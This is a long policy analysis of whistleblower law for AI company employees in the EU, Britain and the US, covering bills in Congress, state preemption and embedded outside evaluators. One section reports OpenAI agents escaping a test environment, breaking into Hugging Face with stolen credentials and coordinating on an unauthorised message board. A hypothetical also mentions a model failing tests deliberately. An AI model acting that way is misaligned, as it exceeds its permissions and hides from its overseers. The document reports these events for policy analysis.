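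Models that a developer keeps for its own use are the most uncertain case. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act could apply to them, but treats the question as open. The Act covers systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union", and Commission guidelines give use in internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that exemption for a model that helps design its successors. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether employees can safely report risks that arise only from internal use.

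Whistleblowers are in a better position when the model is intended for the European market. Signatories to the code of practice must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. In the hypothetical case, the developer plans to release the model, so a tester in Europe could report both the inadequate assessment and the breach that the release would probably cause.

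Member states may protect more kinds of reports than the Directive requires, so whether an employee is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law depends on the country. French law covers threats to the general interest, and Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers danger to any individual's health or safety. German law mostly protects only reports of violations.

Human rights law offers a less predictable defence, because the European Court of Human Rights weighs each case on its facts. Raphaël Halet gave a journalist confidential tax documents from his employer, the accounting firm PwC, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court held by 12 votes to five that the fine violated his freedom of expression. It found that the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm from disclosing them, although they did not reveal illegal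 conduct. The judgment came just over eight years after PwC dismissed him.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Supporters of British whistleblower legislation often cited the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Staff had warned the company about this danger several times. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can report information that tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show this and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

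The Act also covers crimes and breaches of legal obligations, including obligations under foreign law. An employee in London could therefore report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

The word "likely" may cause difficulty for the tester in version A. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), a case about a possible future breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "more probable than not". Few testers could show that a biological attack was that probable. They could argue instead that a person is endangered when exposed to a serious risk, whether or not an attack follows. That reading fits the statute's wording, but no tribunal appears to have applied it to an AI model.

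The Act sets the fewest conditions on disclosures to an employer or a legal adviser. A worker may also tell a "prescribed person", a body on an official list, if the matter falls within that body's remit and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Britain has no AI regulator to receive these disclosures, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be on the list. The Information Commissioner's Office is on the list, but it deals with data protection, which does not cover a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

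Workers can disclose more widely, including to the press, under stricter conditions. They must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. They must also normally have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They do not need to have reported it earlier if the failure is exceptionally serious. A tribunal will consider who received the information, so a tester who gave a newspaper only the conclusion would have a stronger case than one who handed over the prompts.

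The Act voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. It doesn't expressly grant immunity from a claim for breach of confidence, but judges have long recognised a public interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former technicians gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine used by the police. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper use them because drivers might be wrongly convicted, even though the company had done nothing unlawful. The documents were much like a finding that an AI model has a dangerous capability, except that publishing them could not have helped anyone build a weapon.

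A dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the main reason for it, however briefly the person was employed, and the compensation has no upper limit. An employee who applies within seven days can ask the tribunal to order that their pay continue until the case ends. But employees with less than two years' service generally have to prove the reason for their dismissal, a heavier burden than the EU Directive imposes.

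### Proposals for reform

Parliament has changed the British law only slightly in recent years. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers can report, from April 2026, and provided for extending the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six. Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that could set standards and act on reports. Several private members' bills have proposed one, but none appears to have become law. Adding an AI body to the list of prescribed persons would be simpler, since a minister can do it by order.

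The EU Directive required the European Commission to assess by December 2025 whether to extend it to further areas. No amendment covering dangers outside EU law appears to have followed. Ireland had no prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, but employees can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner instead.

### London, Dublin and San Francisco

The table compares employees of the same US company who have made the same finding.

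| | London | Dublin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Danger to any person's health or safety | Danger to any person's health or safety | Catastrophic risk only, and only for "covered employees" |
| Disclosure to the press | Protected under strict conditions | Protected under conditions | Not protected by whistleblower statutes |
| Contract terms that block a protected report | Void | Void | Banned for covered employees |
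| Proof in a dismissal case | Disclosure must be the main reason; newer staff must usually prove it | Employer must justify the dismissal | Disclosure need only be a contributing factor under SB 53 |
| Specialist authority for AI reports | None | AI Office | None, but the Attorney General receives reports |

The Dublin employee is in the strongest position. Irish law covers the danger itself, there is probably also a breach of the AI Act, and the employer has to explain the dismissal. However, the Irish Act could exclude a tester's report, because it does not cover matters that it is the worker's job to detect unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. A tester would therefore do better to report the decision to release the model as well as the test result.

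The London employee is better protected than most colleagues in San Francisco, especially engineers who discover the danger by chance, since SB 53 may not cover them. The comparison is closer for safety testers. SB 53 gives a tester in San Francisco a clear official recipient, an easier standard of proof and a chance to recover legal fees, which British tribunals rarely award. The tester in London is better protected once an internal report has failed and the press may be the only remaining option.

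Where employees work may matter less for protecting their money. Employees abroad often hold shares in the American parent company under American contracts, and a local tribunal might struggle to make the parent restore shares they have lost.

A San Francisco employee can use the AI Office's channel too, but AIWI warns that people whose contracts are not under EU law do not get the EU's protection against retaliation. The American immunity does not appear to cover disclosures to foreign regulators, so the employee could also face a trade secret lawsuit at home for sending the AI Office the same prompts that a colleague in Dublin could lawfully send.

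## Bills in the United States Congress, 2025 and 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the national whistleblower laws that AI company employees in Britain and Ireland can rely on. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills that would protect AI employees, require developers to disclose what they find, or both. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

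Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the Senate on 15 May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill (H.R. 3460) in the House the same day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

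Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026 combined safety rules for developers with a whistleblower section and a three-year override of state laws. On 23 July, they and four other members introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which develops the draft's safety rules but does not ban retaliation against whistleblowers.

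| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected content | Violations of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Violations of federal AI law | None |
| Recipients | Supervisors and colleagues with authority to act; regulators and law enforcement; the Attorney General; Congress | People inside the company and authorities outside it | The Commerce Department accepts incident reports from anyone, without protecting the sender's job |
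| Covered workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | None |
| NDAs and arbitration | No contract can waive the rights or force a dispute into arbitration | No forced arbitration | No rule |
| Remedies for workers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | None |
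| Last recorded step | Sent to Senate and House committees in May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |

The defence amendment follows the first column. On 24 June, the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), meaning that senators could call it up later but had not yet debated it. Senators filed more than 200 other amendments that day, and most such amendments never get a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no step for that bill after its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

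### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The Grassley bill would help the tester in version A of the invented case, where the developer says nothing false. The tester could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without naming a law the developer had broken. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature.

The standard is easier to meet than California's. SB 53 protects a report of danger only if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report substantial and specific dangers, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Under this standard, the tester would not have to argue about whether the model's help was "expert-level" or how many people an attack might injure.

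The Grassley bill would also protect people whom SB 53 leaves out, including contractors and most engineers who come across a danger by chance. It would apply to any employer in commerce, so a hospital technician who reported a faulty diagnostic system would have the same rights as a researcher at a frontier developer.

A separate clause covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about foreign spies would have fitted this clause well if a court counted board members as people who work for the company and have authority to act. The clause would not have covered his sharing of a document with outside researchers, which OpenAI gave as its reason for firing him.

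However, the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger alone. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend that Congress delete those words. They object that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that no comparable federal statute requires this. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to a cosmetic measure and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

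The wording could also weaken protection for an employee's first warning. If a tester tells a manager about the weapons result on the day of the test, nobody has had time to respond to the danger. The developer could therefore argue that the bill does not protect the warning, an argument it would not have under New York law. The tester could reply that the bill covers any information "regarding" a violation and requires only a reasonable belief. The extra words could give companies time to fix a problem before an agency hears of it, but that is a better reason to encourage internal reports than to let a company fire the person who made one.

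As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department, could take the case to a federal jury if the department was slow, and would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The bill gives employees years to go to court, but its Labor Department procedure comes from an aviation statute that allows only 90 days for the initial complaint. Because a case has to start at the department, employees who know only about the longer deadline could miss the shorter one and lose their claims.

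### Shares, visas and outside testers

Gitau and colleagues support the Grassley bill and think it already meets most standards of good whistleblower law. Their main concern about its remedies is that it offers double back pay without saying whether pay includes equity. There is little case law on unvested equity, and in one recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options were not wages.

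For an Anthropic engineer on the self-reported median pay, double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court left out equity, and about $1.1 million if it included equity. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the statute, and suggest that letting a whistleblower's shares vest early could be an incentive, much like the SEC's awards.

The bill's list of forbidden reprisals also omits immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose giving whistleblowers whose visas are at risk up to two years of work authorisation and protection from removal, renewable while the complaint is pending. These protections would begin once the whistleblower made a credible showing of retaliation, because a visa can expire long before a case ends. The proposal would also let a court or official intervene before the final judgment, and would presume retaliation if an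 employer acted against the whistleblower within 90 days of a report.

The bill could leave people who test models for outside evaluators partly unprotected, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. It would stop an evaluator from firing its own researcher over a report, but a developer that doesn't pay the researcher could respond by ending the researcher's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

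The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that such definitions matter. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read the Act so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, often because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries expressly.

Some of their other proposals would be harder to pass. They want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $200 million for a company earning $20 billion a year. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime. Developers would take large fines seriously, but the fines could lead companies that might have accepted the existing bill to oppose it. Naming equity in the bill would provoke much less opposition and would address the loss that employees are most likely to fear.

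### Contracts that silence people in advance

The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act justify it mainly by pointing to restrictive contracts. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Sen. Chris Coons's office blamed severance agreements and NDAs for a "chilling effect" on employees who might otherwise approach the government. Groups supporting the bill made a similar argument in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

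Yet the bill does not prohibit a developer from writing such a contract. Under the bill, no agreement can waive an employee's rights, so a developer that fired or threatened a whistleblower could not use an NDA to justify it. Gitau and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late for most people, because it helps only those who know their rights and are willing to speak. An employee who believes a broad confidentiality clause and stays silent never makes a protected disclosure, so the bill's protections never apply.

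Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Their draft would cover any confidentiality or non-disparagement clause that someone could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. OpenAI's exit agreements, which stayed secret for years, support their argument.

The proposal does not make clear who would look for prohibited contracts. The Labor Department mostly waits for a dismissed worker to complain, so the ban would again depend on an employee coming forward unless Congress gave some agency the power to demand developers' standard contracts.

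Gitau and three colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, would also protect some disclosures to the press, which no federal bill does. Their conditions closely follow the EU's, and the protection would not cover classified information. Ganz and Koch elsewhere advise against asking American legislators for such a rule. The press protection is probably the least likely of the group's recommendations to pass.

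### The objection about trade secrets

The Grassley bill does not mention trade secrets, and a developer could fairly object to that. The federal immunity of 2016 applies only if the employee discloses a secret in confidence. The Grassley bill would forbid retaliation for a report to any member of Congress, even if the employee did not ask for confidentiality. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read a developer's test prompts aloud there and the developer could not sue the senator. If the disclosure involved a biological weapons result, the danger to the public would be a better reason for concern than the developer's loss.

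The Grassley bill limits who may receive a report, so it largely avoids LawAI's concern that broad protection could cover theft by rivals. An engineer who took model weights to a competitor would not be protected, because competitors are not among the permitted recipients. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so it does not protect someone who breaks into a system to obtain the evidence.

The word "lawful" is a problem for honest employees too. Suppose the tester in version A gives a federal agency the prompts behind the weapons result. The developer could argue that the prompts were trade secrets, so disclosing them was unlawful and the bill did not protect the tester. The tester could not easily rely on the 2016 immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but only to define which reports it protects. It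 does not make the failure illegal, so a court might well refuse to count it as a violation of law when applying the immunity.

Congress could address both sides' concerns with an amendment extending the trade secret immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger, provided the employee makes them in confidence to a named official who can store the material securely. The employee could then hand over evidence without fear of a lawsuit, and the developer would know where its secrets had gone.

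Companies may also object to the bill's breadth, because it covers any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development or use of AI, which could include an unpaid overtime claim at an AI company. In California, business groups called the danger standard in SB 53 subjective, and they could say the same of the standard in this bill. However, employers' lawyers can consult decades of decisions on "substantial and specific danger", which they can't do for the phrase about an appropriate response.

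### Section 113 and the limits of reporting violations

The whistleblower section of the June draft is much narrower. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that section 113 would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. It offers the same main remedies as the Grassley bill. Sayidali and colleagues add that the draft protects both internal and external reports and bars forced-arbitration clauses.

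Section 113 would be almost useless by itself, because there is very little federal AI law to violate. The draft would add some by requiring developers to publish their risk assessments when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. In version A, the tester could therefore report that the developer had left both results out of its published assessment. A tester would have no protection for reporting only that the model was dangerous, or for speaking up before the developer had missed any deadline.

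Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The criticism is justified on whistleblowing. Obernolte had already sponsored the House version of the Grassley bill, so he could have used its broader wording, which protects reports of danger.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make companies disclose

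The FRONTIER Act places duties on three tiers of companies. A frontier developer meets the same computing threshold as in California. A large developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the bill counts spending, its large tier would include a well-funded company whose revenue was below California's $500 million threshold.

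Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model, including the catastrophic-risk assessments it had carried out under its safety framework and their results. Catastrophic risk is defined much as in SB 53, except that a model's help with a weapon counts if it is unavailable to the public, even if it is not expert-level. The developer in version A would probably break this rule by leaving out both findings, though it could raise the same defences as in California.

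In version B, the developer would claim in its public report that the risk is low, and the bill forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in these reports. The ban is weaker than California's because it applies only to the reports, so a developer could make the same claim in an interview without breaking this rule.

The bill would let developers redact their reports on much the same grounds as in California, including trade secrets, and also to protect their methods of preventing risk. As in California, they would have to justify each redaction. The bill adds a requirement to send the unredacted version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is an improvement because the official could compare the two versions without waiting for an employee to point out a bad redaction.

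Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. They could redact the published assessment only as far as reasonably necessary. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The bill has no such procedure for the reports that accompany a new model. It also exempts the licensed assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not use the Act to obtain the redacted passages.

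A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Incidents would include the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and the same kind of deception as in California. The tester could therefore again argue that the hypothetical model's deliberate failures count as an incident.

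Models that a developer keeps for its own use would be partly covered. Every three months, large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, unless the two agreed on another reasonable schedule. State attorneys general could choose to receive these summaries and the incident reports.

The fines could be much larger than California's. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could lead to fines of $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No federal agency now has a power designed for suspending dangerous AI models, and a tester's warning would be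 far more useful to an official who could act on it.

### The employee's place in the FRONTIER Act

The bill gives employees a way to send that warning but does not protect them if they do. The Under Secretary would have to set up a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and any "member of the public", a phrase broad enough to include a developer's own staff. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review the others. The channel covers incidents, so a tester could use it for the deception result but probably not for the weapons result, which has not yet harmed anyone.

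Auditors and licensed assessors would have access to a developer's staff as well as its documents. A tester might therefore have to answer an assessor's questions about an omitted result, but the bill would not stop the developer from firing the tester for answering honestly.

Obernolte may have intended his earlier whistleblower bill to protect employees who report violations. The two subjects may have been kept apart because Congress sends most employment bills to a different committee. If both bills passed, every duty in the FRONTIER Act would be federal law, so employees could report violations under the Grassley bill, and the trade secret immunity would cover their evidence. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, employees would have more violations to report but would still depend on state law for protection against dismissal.

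### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, some of those state laws. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

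It is unclear whether the whistleblower clauses in the California and Illinois laws would survive Section 9. There is a strong argument that the ban on retaliation would stay in place, because Section 9 describes disclosures and reports that a developer makes, and an employee who reports to the Attorney General is not the developer. A developer could reply that the summary names the three statutes as a whole, and that protecting reports about test results is an obligation "with respect to" disclosing them. Section 9 preserves state laws that do not target AI developers, but these clauses do target them.

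California's requirement for an anonymous internal channel would be easier to challenge than its ban on retaliation, because it makes the developer set up a process and give people information about safety concerns. Those duties look more like the ones Congress would be taking over. The word "new" adds to the uncertainty, since a state could argue that it excludes laws already in force.

The general whistleblower statutes of all three states would remain in force, because they apply to every industry. They also cover violations of federal law, so an employee in California could use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the FRONTIER Act. Employees in New York and Illinois could still report a danger even if no law had been broken, but employees in California would lose that right if SB 53's whistleblower clause no longer applied.

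The June draft would have been worse for safety testers. Its section 121 would have overridden, for three years, any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models. A developer would have had a better case that this included SB 53's whistleblower clause, and section 113 would have replaced that clause with protection only for reports of violations. A safety tester in San Francisco could therefore have had less protection under the federal law, despite its whistleblower provisions, than under the state law it displaced.

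The FRONTIER Act sets no delay for preemption, but it would give large developers a year to publish a safety framework and the Under Secretary 180 days to open the reporting channel. States might have to stop enforcing their rules before the federal ones took effect, leaving employees with fewer violations to report in the meantime. The Act also omits the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, so states could not expect to get their powers back.

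Congress could prevent most of these disputes by adding a sentence that preserves state whistleblower protections and by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin. Neither change would interfere with a single national standard for what developers must publish.

### Reports of capabilities, and payment for tips

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to requiring companies to report a capability finding in its own right. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill of 25 June would make developers tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

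Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the weapons result alone is not an incident, and a developer can wait until release to publish it. Moran's bill could require a report within a week of the test. If the developer failed to make one, the tester in version A would have a violation to report before the model reached the public. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. A threshold that required certainty would exclude many results on which competent testers disagree.

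The FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026 would help mainly in version B. Representatives Jan Schakowsky, Trahan and Tom Kean introduced it on 9 October. It would protect current and former employees who tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about violations of consumer protection or antitrust law, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office. A developer might be deceiving consumers if it told customers its model was low-risk while hiding contrary results. The tester would not have to show that the claim mattered to investors.

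The bill would also create incentives for whistleblowers, which the Grassley bill does not. If these were paid as a share of the money collected, like the SEC's awards, they might often be small, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Such awards would also do little for a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law, since there would be no penalty to share.

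An office able to understand the report would be more valuable to that tester than the chance of an award. The Grassley bill lets employees go to any regulator but does not make any regulator responsible for assessing AI dangers. The FRONTIER Act would create an official with that expertise but let the official ignore employees' reports. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the Under Secretary to review these reports, keep the employees' identities confidential and tell them the outcome, much as the EU's AI Office promises to do.

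## Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals, July to November 2026

While these bills waited in Congress, frontier developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices under contract. An evaluator can publish a capability finding under its own name, so the employee who explained it does not have to become a whistleblower, though that employee may still be at risk. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, one of whom was its technical contact with METR, and the two sides disagree about why.

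### The Hugging Face break-in and the White House accord

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. On 26 August, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

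*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that the company kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. California law may not have required more. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee who thought the company was too slow might have had no violation to report.

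The safety lab Apollo Research drew a different lesson in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the reasoning is sound. Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release, too late to see how it had behaved during training and internal use.

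In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea on 12 September. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

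A moral commitment gives employees very little legal help. A developer that hides a result from its evaluator breaks the accord, but that alone does not break the law. The federal trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected legal violations, so it would not protect an employee who reported only a breach of the accord. That could change if a large frontier developer wrote the commitment into its SB 53 safety framework, which it is legally bound to follow.

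### Two accounts of the dismissals

According to Koch, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang two days after it signed the accord. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI's first explanation was that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). On 9 October, OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends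 firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including a number of violations. It did not say publicly what each person had done, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

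The three gave their account in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on 8 October, and in separate posts. They deny misconduct and say that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They also deny telling The Information about concerns over the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, the subject of an article on 1 September. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

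- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.
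- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI has published less detail, but employers have ordinary reasons to say little about individual dismissals, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The three can describe their own conduct and what managers told them, but not the evidence OpenAI may hold. The two accounts could both be partly true, since talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job even if a particular message broke a rule about how to do it.

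The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 9 October mentions no lawsuit or complaint to an agency. A lawsuit could come much later, because California employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. A claim in private arbitration might leave no public record.

### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

Even if a court found that a developer had dismissed an employee for what they told an evaluator, the employee would still need a statute that protects the disclosure, and no US statute clearly does. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, the Dodd-Frank Act covers only disclosures to the SEC, and SB 53's list of recipients omits evaluators. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a colleague who can investigate a violation, but an evaluator's staff are not the employee's colleagues.

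Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, leaves more room for argument. It protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An evaluator that a listed company brings in after an incident might fit those words, but the more independent the evaluator, the harder it is to argue that it works for the company. The employee would also have to report fraud or a breach of SEC rules, and a dangerous test result seldom involves either.

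Illinois's general whistleblower law comes closest, because it may cover a disclosure to a manager at an evaluator. But the manager has to make the employer aware of the disclosure, so the employee cannot count on staying anonymous.

An employee could also argue that telling an evaluator was an indirect disclosure to the government, which the federal immunity covers. Evaluators do speak to officials. For example, METR lists written Senate testimony from its president, Chris Painter, about the Hugging Face incident, dated 30 September. However, the employee would have to show that the information was meant for an official, in confidence, to report a suspected violation. The Boeing auditors made a similar argument about disclosures to the press and lost, although they relied on a different statute.

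A contract between the developer and the evaluator solves part of this problem, because a company that has agreed to share a secret cannot easily sue an employee for sharing it as agreed. But the contract is between two organisations. It may entitle the evaluator to certain training records without saying which employees may hand them over, through what channel or with whose approval. Unless the developer's internal rules settle these details clearly, an employee whom a manager has told to help the evaluator may have to guess what is allowed.

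Vague rules help an employee who is sued over a disclosure, because the developer would have to prove that it had not authorised the disclosure. They protect much less against dismissal, because an employer can generally dismiss an at-will employee for breaking an unwritten rule, or even for a breach that never happened. The vagueness helps a dismissed employee only if they can first identify a protected disclosure. It may then suggest that the employer's stated reason is a pretext.

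Developers could easily remove most of this uncertainty by giving staff written instructions on what they may share and who approves the rest, and by promising not to penalize anyone for answering an evaluator honestly. Employees could rely on that promise more safely if it appeared in their own contracts, since a court might hold that the developer's agreement with the evaluator gives them no rights.

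### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic published its approach on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations. Transluce describes its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research does so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

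| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
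| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Two reports, with conditions on using what employees say |
| Right to explain limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic gives METR broader access. METR's staff use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*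 (2026), thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The lack of a veto, also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), is a real concession, because Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's review of the misalignment section of its August risk report. METR published that review five days after the new terms.

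OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it, but a delay past a model's release would leave users without the warning when they most need it. At Anthropic, METR published its main report a week after it finished its work, which suggests delay was not a serious obstacle there.

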